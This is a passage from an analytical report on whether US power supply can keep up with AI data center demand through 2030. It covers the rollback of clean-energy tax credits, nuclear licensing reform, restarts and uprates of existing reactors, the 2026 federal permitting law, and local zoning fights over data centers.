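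In 2025, three research groups estimated the law's effects. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, lowered its forecast for new wind, solar and storage through 2030 by almost a quarter. Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected that the law would cut additions of clean generating capacity between 2025 and 2035 by 53–59%, depending on assumptions such as fuel prices and equipment costs. Princeton University's REPEAT project estimated that the law would reduce the country's clean electricity generation in 2035 by at least 820 TWh.

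BloombergNEF compared the new law with its own earlier forecast, while Rhodium Group and REPEAT compared it with a scenario in which the 2022 credits continued. That scenario makes the losses they estimate look larger, because many of the plants counted as lost existed only in a forecast of very rapid growth. Still, the longer forecasts show much deeper cuts, as one would expect from the deadlines.

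REPEAT's 820 TWh averages 94 GW over a year, nearly as much as Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need in 2030. In these models, gas replaces most of that electricity because existing plants run more often and companies build new ones. Customers pay more and emissions rise, but the result isn't a 94 GW shortage. The assumption that companies can build more gas plants looks weaker now that large turbines are hard to buy before 2031.

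The loss also looks much smaller at peak demand. Suppose developers would otherwise keep adding wind and solar at the rate EIA expects for 2027, and the law cuts that rate in half. The country would add 20 GW less solar and 5 GW less wind each year. By PJM's ratings, planners would count on only about 4.3 GW of that 25 GW at the peak.

### Whether AI companies need this power

Many people in the energy industry argue that the rollback hits AI directly because wind, solar and batteries are the sources developers can build fastest. Solar and wind made up more than 95% of the generating capacity added in the first quarter of 2026 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar and Wind Account for 95% of New U.S. Power Capacity*). EIA expects US electricity generation to rise by 170 TWh from 2025 to 2027, with almost all the growth coming from renewables. Combined output from gas, coal and nuclear plants should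 stay about flat over the same period.

The counterargument is that AI companies can pay the unsubsidized price and need firm power most. The claim about price is right, as the solar farm's numbers show, and few of the data centers due before 2028 depend on a wind farm that is still waiting for a permit.

More developers are pairing solar farms with batteries. About 16% of new solar capacity in 2026 shared a site with batteries, as does more than 30% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026). Solar also reduces gas use during the day, but it doesn't reduce the number of gas plants needed for a long stretch of cold, dark weather.

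Congress kept the tax credit for battery storage, the technology that now adds the most firm supply, and investors seem to expect its growth to continue. The solar industry's trade group and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence counted 48.3 gigawatt-hours of new storage in the first nine months of 2026, up 20% from a year earlier. They forecast a US total of 708 gigawatt-hours in 2030, up from just over 200 today, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026). A trade group has an interest in optimistic forecasts, and this one could prove too high if developers can't find enough cells from outside China.

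The rollback should therefore matter little for AI before 2028. From 2028 to 2030, the main losses will be wind farms that missed the deadline and solar farms that can't connect in time. The large losses come after 2030, when the protected projects run out and operators of data centers that opened on their own gas turbines may be asking for grid power.

This evidence favors the short-delay view through 2030, and the permit cases give the rules view some support. The clearest test will be how much solar and wind opens in 2028, the first year that projects started after the deadline get no credit. If new solar fell well below 30 GW that year, without a matching rise in batteries or gas, it would mean the rollback had started to limit supply while AI demand was still growing.

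## Whether nuclear licensing reform can deliver power in time

Nuclear plants kept their tax credit in the 2025 law, and they supply firm power, which AI companies need most. The federal government has also sped up licensing for new reactors. But licensing is only part of a reactor's schedule, and almost all the nuclear power that could arrive by 2030 will come from existing plants.

### How much of the schedule is licensing

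A developer needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a reactor's design and its site. Under the older rules, called Part 50, the NRC issues a construction permit first and an operating license later. Under Part 52, which dates from 1989, it can issue one combined license before construction. The developer then builds the plant, loads the fuel and spends several months raising the reactor to full power.

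The newest large US reactors are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which produce about 1.1 GW each. Vogtle 3 took almost 17 years from the first site application to commercial operation.

| Stage at Vogtle 3 | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Site permit and combined license | August 2006 to February 2012 | 66 months |
| Preparation after the license | February 2012 to March 2013 | 13 months |
| Construction, from first reactor concrete to fuel loading | March 2013 to October 2022 | 115 months |
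| Fuel loading and start-up | October 2022 to July 2023 | 9 months |

Licensing took about a third of the project's total time. If it had taken 18 months, the plant would have opened four years sooner, but the project would still have lasted almost 13 years. The four-year estimate may overstate the time saved, because the company began preparing the site before it had the combined license. But some of the construction delay came from design changes that needed NRC approval, so regulation also contributed to the delay after licensing.

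The next reactor of this design should be faster to build, since engineers have now finished the drawings and built it twice. If a developer applies in January 2027, gets a permit in mid-2028 and then builds in five to six years, about as fast as France did in the 1970s, the reactor would open in 2033 or 2034. Without licensing, it would open in 2032 at the earliest.

### What the reforms changed

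The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews by about half. It also told the NRC to decide within 25 months on some new reactors at existing nuclear sites. (An advanced reactor usually means one with a new design, often cooled by something other than ordinary water.)

In May 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and orders a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules, as the law firm K&L Gates describes it in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

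The main new rule so far is Part 53, which the NRC finalized in March 2026. Part 50 was written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with another design has to request exemptions from requirements that don't fit. Part 53 sets safety standards that apply to any design, and it bases more of them on an analysis of each reactor's risks. The NRC (2026) says developers will also be able to complete licensing in stages.

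Part 53 is optional, and developers couldn't apply under it before April 29, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. An 18-month review that began that day would end in late October 2027. The rule therefore can't have led to any of the approvals the NRC has issued so far, and a plant licensed under it is unlikely to produce power before the 2030s.

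Two other routes avoid an NRC license at first. The Energy Department can authorize test reactors, and the Defense Department can authorize reactors that serve the military. One of the 2025 orders calls for a reactor at a domestic military base by September 30, 2028. A company that wants to sell power commercially would generally still need an NRC license. To shorten that review, the NRC has proposed letting applicants reuse the two departments' design approvals and tests, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

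### How long recent reviews took

The NRC now reviews reactors much faster than it reviewed Vogtle. The table counts from the date it accepted each application.

| Project | Review | Accepted | Decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Combined license | May 2008 | February 2012 | 44 months |
| Kairos Power's Hermes, a test reactor | Construction permit | November 2021 | December 2023 | 24 months |
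| Kairos Power's Hermes 2 | Construction permit | September 2023 | November 2024 | 14 months |
| NuScale's 77 MW reactor | Design approval | July 2023 | May 2025 | 22 months |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, Wyoming | Construction permit | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 months |
| X-energy's Long Mott plant, Texas | Construction permit | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 months |

Vogtle's review covered both construction and operation. The four construction permits don't cover operation, so TerraPower and X-energy each need a separate operating license. If X-energy's operating review also took 18 months, its two reviews would total three years, not much less than Vogtle's single review. But the NRC can do the operating review during construction, so it would delay the plant only if it finished after construction did.

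The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's 345 MW plant in less than 18 months (NRC, 2026). The whole process ended five months ahead of the original schedule but three months behind a revised one, according to *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, published by the American Nuclear Society, a professional group.

X-energy is a stronger example of success under the 18-month limit. The NRC had told applicants to expect a construction permit to take about 36 months, Utility Dive reports. Part of the time saved came from X-energy's preparation, as it had been discussing its design with the NRC since 2018. The agency also wrote a short environmental assessment for the site instead of a full environmental impact statement like the one for TerraPower's plant.

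The executive order is not the only reason licensing has sped up. Kairos got its second permit in 14 months, before the order was issued, because the NRC had already studied a similar reactor. Reviewing similar designs may therefore save as much time as new deadlines. X-energy's chief executive also credited reforms that Congress had passed over the previous six years.

The X-energy permit also shows how little a fast review can do by itself. The plant's four 80 MW reactors would supply heat and electricity to a chemical complex owned by Dow, with only the surplus going to the grid. Dow hasn't decided whether to build it. The company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says start-up could come early next decade, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). (An SMR is a small modular reactor, which companies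 hope to build largely in factories.)

### What the pilot reactors proved

The Energy Department's pilot program aimed to have three test reactors reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. Four reactors met the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity reached criticality by July 1. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed early on July 4, eight months after the company broke ground.

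At least three of the four ran at zero power. In a zero-power test, the chain reaction produces almost no heat, so the reactor stays below its operating temperature and the cooling system is barely used. The test confirms that the fuel and core behave as engineers calculated. It also shows that a small company can obtain fuel, get federal authorization and build a reactor within about a year, which many people in the industry doubted.

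The test doesn't show that the reactor can generate electricity, run for years without frequent repairs or compete on cost. Leaks, corrosion and failed pumps mostly appear after long operation at high temperature. A 1 GW campus would also need 200 of these reactors, because Ward 250 is designed for only 5 MW, as World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) reports. Valar plans sites with thousands of reactors, but it would have to build a factory and probably get an NRC license first.

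### Restarts and upgrades

The fastest way to add nuclear power is to reopen a closed plant. Companies are trying to reopen three, with a combined capacity of almost 2.3 GW: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the Crane Clean Energy Center (formerly Three Mile Island 1) in Pennsylvania.

To restart a closed reactor, its owner has to regain the authority to operate it and repair or replace old equipment. Moore explains in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* that the license stops authorizing operation once the owner certifies that the reactor has closed for good and its fuel has been removed.

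Palisades, an 805 MW plant that closed in 2022, is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, had hoped to restart it by the end of 2025. Workers began loading fuel in late August 2026 but had to stop in September after one fuel assembly tilted. Engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it within two weeks. In October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant could restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). On November 30, the reactor was fully fueled but still in cold shutdown (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the reactor and start the chain reaction. Repairs and fuel handling caused much of this delay, and a faster licensing decision wouldn't have prevented it.

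Crane's most serious delay could have come from the grid. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, plans to restart the 837 MW reactor in 2027 and sell its output to Microsoft for 20 years. In March 2026, Reuters reported on a PJM analysis suggesting that the plant might not be connected until 2031, according to ANS's *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said the reactor would start sooner, and that 2031 was when PJM could give it full credit toward meeting peak demand.

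In June, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Crane (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026)). In July, federal regulators said the restart was on track for mid-2027 (The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026)). The case supports the rules view because Crane already had a building, a reactor and power lines but still might have waited four years for full use of the grid, and a regulatory decision removed much of that risk.

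Owners can also increase the output of reactors that are already running. In an uprate, the owner installs better turbines, pumps or instruments, usually while the plant is shut for refueling. The NRC must approve any increase in the reactor's heat output. Constellation's October deal with Google would add 890 MW for $4.3 billion, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. If that is the full cost of the work, it comes to about $4,800 per kilowatt, less than a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt. A similar deal with Amazon brings the total to almost 1.1 GW (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

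### What the technology companies have bought

Many nuclear deals add no new electricity. If a company contracts for the output of a reactor that already serves the grid, its data center gets power, but other customers need electricity from another source. The table lists the largest deals, with the capacity and dates the companies announced.

| Buyer | Source | Capacity | Promised date | Adds supply? |
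|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse plants, Ohio | 2,176 MW | From late 2026 | No |
| Amazon | Talen's Susquehanna plant, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | In full by 2032 | No |
| Meta | Constellation's Clinton plant, Illinois | 1,121 MW | June 2027 | Only 30 MW |
| Microsoft | Crane restart | 837 MW | 2027 | Yes |
| Google | Duane Arnold restart | 615 MW | Early 2029 | Yes |
| Google and Amazon | Upgrades at Constellation plants | Almost 1,100 MW | First Google upgrade by 2028 | Yes |
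| Meta | Upgrades at Vistra plants | 433 MW | By 2034 | Yes |
| Google | New Kairos reactors | 500 MW | 2030 to 2035 | Yes |
| Meta | New Oklo reactors, Ohio | 1,200 MW | 2030 to 2034 | Yes |
| Meta | Two new TerraPower reactors | 690 MW | From 2032 | Yes |
| Amazon | New X-energy reactors, Washington State | 320 MW | Early 2030s | Yes |

These deals total about 10.9 GW, of which 5.2 GW comes from plants already running. Restarts and upgrades account for about 3 GW. The other 2.7 GW would come from new reactor designs, none of which has operated commercially in the United States.

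A contract for existing power can still help if it keeps a plant open. The Clinton plant nearly closed in 2017, and the Illinois subsidy that saved it ends in 2027. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Constellation has also started offering contracts that combine its existing reactors with new batteries, generation or customers who agree to cut their use. Whether such a deal eases a shortage depends on how much of the added capacity is new.

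### Fuel, cost and labor

Several new reactor designs, including those of TerraPower, X-energy and Oklo, need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which US companies barely produce. HALEU contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, while most existing reactors use fuel with less than 5%. Russia was the only commercial supplier of HALEU when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. TerraPower then postponed its Wyoming plant by at least two years.

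The Energy Department has estimated that US developers could need more than 40 metric tons of HALEU by 2030. Centrus, the only US producer at the time, had made 0.9 tons under its federal contract by mid-2025. The department has since funded more enrichment plants, but they will take years to build. Government stocks can supply the small amount of fuel a test reactor needs, but not enough for a fleet of commercial reactors. Restarted reactors, upgraded reactors and large reactors like Vogtle's avoid this problem because they use ordinary fuel.

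High costs have stopped a reactor project that had already passed much of its licensing. In 2023, a group of Utah utilities canceled a 462 MW plant that would have used NuScale's reactors, after the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. Vogtle's two new reactors cost about $35 billion, or $16,000 per kilowatt, up from an original estimate of $14 billion.

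AI companies could afford even Vogtle's costs. If investors want a 7% annual return over 40 years, the plant runs 92% of the time, and fuel and operations cost $30 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $180 per megawatt-hour. Electricity for a 1 GW campus would then cost roughly $1.6 billion a year, or 4–5% of Dylan Patel's estimate of annual revenue for a site that size. The bigger problem is finding someone to risk tens of billions of dollars a decade before the plant earns anything. *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration plans $17.5 billion in loans to support ten large reactors, which would cover the full cost of only one at Vogtle's price.

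Labor would also limit a rapid expansion. More than 9,000 people worked at Vogtle at its peak, many of them welders, pipefitters and electricians. Builders of data centers and gas plants now want the same workers. Vogtle's experienced crews could have moved straight to another reactor when they finished in 2024, but no US utility had one ready to build.

### Objections to faster licensing

Critics say the reforms weaken the NRC's independence. Congress created the agency in 1974 because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Executive Order 14300 gives the White House more influence over the agency's rules, and President Trump fired an NRC commissioner in June 2025. The Energy Department's pilot program goes further, because the same department sets a political deadline, promotes the reactors and decides whether they are safe.

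Supporters reply that the department has authorized test reactors at its laboratories for decades, and that a small reactor at a remote site holds far less radioactive material than a commercial plant. This is a reasonable defense of the tests but a weaker defense of the NRC's plan to reuse the department's approvals, because a mistake in the department's review could then carry over to commercial plants near towns.

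The technical dispute is over how much evidence the NRC should require before construction. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of new reactor designs, objects that some of them have no conventional containment building to hold in radioactive material after an accident. X-energy relies instead on a ceramic coating around each fuel particle, and it expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for conventional reactors. A smaller zone would make it easier to put reactors beside data centers, but the case for it depends on the coating performing as well in service as it has in tests.

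NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says the X-energy review was rigorous, and the agency can still refuse an operating license. But once a company has spent billions of dollars on a plant, regulators will find it harder to demand major changes. Deferring a difficult question until the operating license review may therefore save time at first but cause a long delay later.

Combs (2026) reports in *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* that opponents have raised safety concerns about restarts too. Inspectors at Palisades found widespread cracking in its steam generator tubes, and Holtec repaired many of them with metal sleeves. A serious fault at a reopened plant could delay the other restarts, so careful inspections also help keep those projects on schedule.

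### How much new nuclear power could arrive

The table gives rough ranges for the capacity that could be added after late 2026. The low figures apply if there are more delays, and the high ones if most companies keep to their plans.

| Source | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 0.8–1.6 GW | 1.6–2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Upgrades | 0–0.2 GW | 0.3–1.5 GW | 2–4 GW |
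| New reactors | Almost none | 0–0.5 GW | 1–8 GW |
| Total | About 1–2 GW | About 2–4 GW | About 5–14 GW |

The figures for 2028 and 2030 depend mostly on restarts and upgrades that already have owners and customers. The 2035 range is much less certain. Its upper end depends on several large reactors beginning construction by about 2029 and taking roughly half as long to build as Vogtle did, and on TerraPower, X-energy and others each completing their first plants and starting more.

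New data centers will need 52 to 73 GW at peak by 2030. Nuclear power could supply about 4 GW of that, or at most about 8%, even if none of it went to other customers. It would still be valuable, because planners can count on nearly all of a reactor's capacity at the peak. At PJM's rating for solar, matching that 4 GW would take about 30 GW of solar farms.

Even if new reactors were approved immediately, there would be too little time to build them before 2030, so the record is against the view that rules are the main limit on them this decade. Nuclear power therefore gives little reason to expect a short delay in that period. If TerraPower's Wyoming plant has its fuel and is running by 2031, the upper half of the 2035 range becomes much more plausible.

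## Federal permitting law and fast-track orders

Every nuclear reactor needs a federal license, but most other parts of an AI project need federal approval only if, for example, they use federal land, fill wetlands or carry gas across state lines. That approval usually requires a review under NEPA, the 1969 environmental law. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (CBS News, 2026) describes as the biggest overhaul of federal project permitting in decades. The law should help some power plants and power lines, but it comes too late for most data centers due before 2029.

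### Which parts of an AI project need a review

NEPA applies when a federal agency takes a "major federal action," such as granting a permit or leasing land. The review informs the agency's decision, but the agency can still approve a harmful project.

Environmental review has three levels. If a project belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect, the agency can use a categorical exclusion and skip the detailed study. If the effects are uncertain, it writes an environmental assessment. If they are likely to be significant, it writes a much longer environmental impact statement.

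| Part of the project | NEPA review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data center on private land | Usually not | County and state officials approve it |
| Data center that fills wetlands | Sometimes | It may need an Army Corps of Engineers permit |
| Data center on federal land | Yes | A federal agency leases the land |
| Gas turbines on private land | Usually not | States issue most air permits |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Yes | FERC approves it |
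| Transmission line | Sometimes | States approve most routes, but federal land requires federal consent |

The same distinction applies to historic-preservation reviews. Holland & Hart's *Permitting the AI Buildout* explains that these reviews cover a data center only if it has a "federal nexus." But a private campus can still rely on infrastructure that needs federal review, such as the gas pipeline for Oracle's New Mexico site.

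### How much delay comes from reviews and lawsuits

Recent environmental impact statements took an average of 4.2 years and ran to about 1,700 pages, according to White House economists cited in EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). In an earlier White House count, covering 2010 to 2018, the average was 4.5 years but the median was 3.5. A few very slow reviews raise the average, so a typical project waits less than the commonly quoted average.

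Only some of this time is delay caused by NEPA. Developers often redesign a project, look for customers or apply for other permits while the review is under way. Even if the review took half as long, some of them would not be ready to build.

Lawsuits can add more time. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) summarizes two studies. Resources for the Future, a research group, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed impact statements. Projects that faced a lawsuit took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the others.

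If lawsuits caused the whole 15-month difference, they added an average of about five months per solar project and seven or eight per wind project. The true effect could be smaller, because opponents are more likely to sue over complicated projects that would have been slow anyway. Many solar farms on private land also need no impact statement.

The Breakthrough Institute, which favors permitting reform, reached a much higher figure. It reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022 and found that lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average. But cases that reach an appeals court last longest, so this average is a poor guide to the delay an ordinary project faces. Agencies won 71% of the energy cases, so much of the delay came from lawsuits that failed.

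### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. The act gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an impact statement, and it set page limits. It also clarified which actions don't count as major federal actions. BCSE, a clean-energy business group, points out that the act left out transmission, pipelines and lawsuits.

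In May 2025, the Supreme Court made it harder to win a NEPA lawsuit. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the government for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The justices ruled 8–0 that the agency didn't have to study those separate projects and that courts should defer to agencies on how far a review needs to go. An agency that approves a gas pipeline can therefore more safely leave the data center that the pipeline would supply out of its review. Both studies of litigation cover mostly older cases, so they probably overstate how much delay lawsuits would cause now, even apart from the new law.

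The White House also withdrew the government-wide NEPA rules in April 2025. Agencies have since written their own procedures, many of them shorter. This gives each agency more freedom, but a project that needs approval from three agencies may have to follow three sets of rules.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on permitting for data centers that add more than 100 MW of load or involve at least $500 million in investment, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. The order told agencies to find categorical exclusions for these projects, and to presume that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. It also told the Army Corps to consider a general permit for data centers and asked agencies to offer federal land. The order is close to what Anthropic had requested. But most data centers need little federal approval, so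 an order to federal agencies can't remove most of their obstacles.

### Data centers on Energy Department land

The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The sites have plenty of land, and some have heavy transmission lines because those sites once enriched uranium or made material for weapons.

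The department wanted the first data centers running by the end of 2027, but it was still choosing developers at the end of 2025. Construction usually takes 18 to 36 months, so a developer who broke ground in early 2026 would finish between mid-2027 and early 2029.

Building on federal land also requires a NEPA review that most private sites avoid. Going through the review is worthwhile if the site already has a strong grid connection. Otherwise, the developer faces the same wait for power as everyone else.

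### Emergency orders to keep old plants open

The government can add to supply much faster by stopping old plants from closing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order a plant to keep running for up to 90 days in an emergency, then renew the order. It first used this power to block planned retirements in May 2025, at the 1,420 MW Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units totaling 760 MW at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year, it had issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado, bringing the total to about 4.2 GW.

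Planners could count on about 3.5 GW of that at peak demand, based on PJM's rating for coal. The orders therefore preserve capacity equal to about 5 to 7% of the 52 to 73 GW that new data centers are expected to need by 2030. They keep the shortfall from growing but add no new capacity. Some of the preserved capacity may also be unusable, since the Colorado unit had broken down shortly before it was due to close.

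Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of keeping the plant open at $80 million from late May to the end of September 2025. That comes to about $430 per megawatt-day, more than the $325 cap in PJM's ordinary capacity auction but less than the $555 PJM was prepared to pay for new supply. Repairs could raise the cost, because owners often stop maintaining plants they expect to close.

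State officials and environmental groups argue that there was no emergency, since the owners and grid operators had planned for these closures. The department replies that demand is growing too fast to retire firm capacity. PJM's failure to buy enough capacity in its auctions supports the department's argument in the Mid-Atlantic, but it doesn't justify an order in Colorado or Washington State.

### How the 2026 law passed

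The House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to narrow NEPA, by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025. It would have limited reviews to a project's immediate effects and given opponents 150 days to sue, according to ION Analytics. It would also have restricted who could sue and what courts could order, according to DLN News (2025). But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats didn't want to speed up permits if the administration could still block wind and solar projects. Two of their negotiators, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, suspended talks that month after the administration halted five offshore wind farms.

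The talks later resumed, and on September 30, 2026, the two Democrats introduced S. 5653, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, with Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. The bill kept much of the House's approach to lawsuits but added transmission reforms and protection for permits that agencies have already issued.

The Senate passed the permitting deal 62–33 on November 19, with 14 Democrats in favor. *Senate passes landmark permitting deal* (Portuondo and Cruz, 2026) reports that Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds voted no because it expands federal power over transmission. Senators never voted on a proposal to ban data centers on public land. The House accepted the Senate's text 249–176 on December 1, and the president signed it two days later.

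### What the law requires

| Subject | New rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessments | One year | EconoTimes |
| Impact statements | Two years, then 90 to 120 days for remaining federal approvals | EconoTimes |
| Time to sue | 150 days, down from as much as six years | Joule Post |
| Who can sue | People who raised the issue during public comment and allege direct harm | Joule Post |
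| What a court can do | Send the review back for correction while the project continues | Joule Post |
| State water certification | Nine months for certain gas and transmission projects, with a higher standard for refusal | Joule Post |
| Transmission costs | Data centers pay the costs assigned to them | EconoTimes |

The one-year and two-year deadlines have been in NEPA since 2023, so they will help only if agencies start to meet them. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposes the law, thinks agencies might. His memo on the bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), describes the deadlines as stringent and enforceable.

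Two other changes probably matter more than the 150-day limit on lawsuits, which may have limited effect because opponents already try to sue quickly, before construction starts. NEPA lawsuits will now start in a federal appeals court, which removes a stage of litigation. A court that finds a flaw in a review also can no longer cancel the permit, so lenders have less reason to wait for the ruling.

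Agencies will also need fewer full reviews. They can combine several categorical exclusions for one project and accept some state or tribal reviews in place of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). A new exclusion covers reconductoring, or replacing the wires on an existing line with ones that carry more power (R Street Institute, *BAAJA Blast Part 2*, 2026).

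Transmission may be the part of the law that matters most for AI. The law gives the federal government more authority to choose routes for certain large lines and to oversee utilities' planning (Geman, 2026, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*). This would make it harder for a single state to block a line that mainly serves its neighbors. FERC has 18 months, until June 2028, to write a rule that combines planning for power plants and transmission. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) also contains a section on speeding up the queues for new power plants.

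The rule on data center costs covers sites used for AI, other software services and cryptocurrency mining. On Dylan Patel's revenue figures, a $500 million grid upgrade would equal only about five days of revenue for a 1 GW campus. The rule might save AI companies time if it makes state regulators and other customers less likely to oppose new power lines. Its effect will depend largely on how FERC decides which costs a data center has caused.

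### When the law could first produce power

The NEPA changes took effect at signing, although agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. The table assumes that a developer with a new project applies in January 2027, agencies meet every deadline and equipment arrives on time. Construction times for gas plants come from Lawson and colleagues, and those for transmission lines come from American Transmission Company.

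| Project | Federal approval | First power |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant whose review is almost finished | Early 2027 | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| New gas plant with an environmental assessment | Early 2028 | Early 2029 to early 2031 |
| New gas plant with an impact statement | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 to spring 2032 |
| New transmission line with an impact statement | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 to spring 2034 |

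A plant whose review is almost finished would probably have opened around the same time anyway, unless a lawsuit stopped it. For a new project that needs an impact statement, the law could cut about two years from the recent average of 4.2 years. The first projects to benefit from that will start producing power in 2030, and transmission lines that result from FERC's planning rule will take longer.

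A shortage of turbines could cancel out much of the gain from faster permits for gas plants. Most large turbines are already sold through 2030, so a developer who gets a permit two years early may spend those two years waiting for a turbine. Replacing wires on existing lines is more likely to help before 2030, since it needs no new route.

The White House has made much larger promises, saying the law will unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). Its economists estimate that finishing impact statements within two years would raise GDP by 0.28 to 0.56% in the long run. That estimate assumes agencies will meet a deadline that has existed since 2023, and it doesn't specify when the power would be available.

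### The environmental case against the law

Bookbinder argues that the bill leaves NEPA in place but makes it unenforceable. If a project can continue while the agency corrects its review, the developer may finish building before anyone learns what the agency missed. The Breakthrough Institute's numbers give this objection some weight. Agencies lost 29% of the appeals over energy projects, so the lawsuits were often justified.

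He considers the permit protections even more dangerous. He says they would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits, even if the project polluted more than expected, and make those terms very hard to enforce. Renewable energy companies wanted protection from an administration that had repeatedly tried to stop their projects, but the bill would also protect gas plants and pipelines. Many environmental groups opposed the bill because they expected it to help gas most, and critics also warned that it would weaken Native American tribes' role in historic-preservation reviews.

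Supporters reply that the old system also held up the projects needed to cut emissions. Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026) argues that permitting delayed well-funded clean energy projects under President Biden long enough for President Trump to kill them. It concedes that state and local rules caused many of the worst offshore wind delays, which the new law may do little to fix. Even opponents liked parts of the bill. Bookbinder says the bill makes renewable permits easier to get and significantly improves transmission policy, and Heatmap notes that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, endorsed the transmission changes.

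The law's effect on emissions will depend on what companies build under it. The Trump administration, which favors fossil fuels, will issue the permits in the next few years. New transmission lines would mostly open later and could carry power from any source.

The evidence partly supports the view that rules set the pace for pipelines, transmission lines and projects on federal land, but federal permits are not the main reason data centers will lack power before 2030. Federal permitting will have mattered more than this evidence suggests if agencies take no more than two years to complete the impact statements they begin in 2027, and developers then start building without waiting for equipment or a grid connection.

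## How state and local decisions speed or stop projects

The new federal permitting law leaves most decisions about data centers on private land to states, counties and cities, which can stop a project or change what it pays for power.

### What each level of government controls

Zoning is the strongest local power. A developer may need a council to rezone its land or grant a special permit, and the council can also change the rules partway through. In Lordstown, Ohio, the developer Bristolville bought land in an industrial zone in February 2025 and sent the village a draft plan for four data centers that October. Two weeks later the council banned data centers. It has since replaced the ban with a moratorium that runs through 2026.

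The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously let the village of Lordstown stop reviewing the developer Bristolville's data center plan after the village imposed a moratorium, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). In Ohio, filing for a permit can protect an applicant from later zoning changes. But Lordstown requires a four-step plan review before anyone can file, and Bristolville had only begun that review. By the end of 2026, the developer will have lost at least 14 months.

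Localities also regulate noise and water use, so they have some control over generators and cooling equipment. They usually have less control over power plants. In Ohio, a state board approves large gas plants even if a town objects, but counties can ban large wind and solar farms from much of their land. A county can therefore accept a data center but ban the solar farms that would help supply it.

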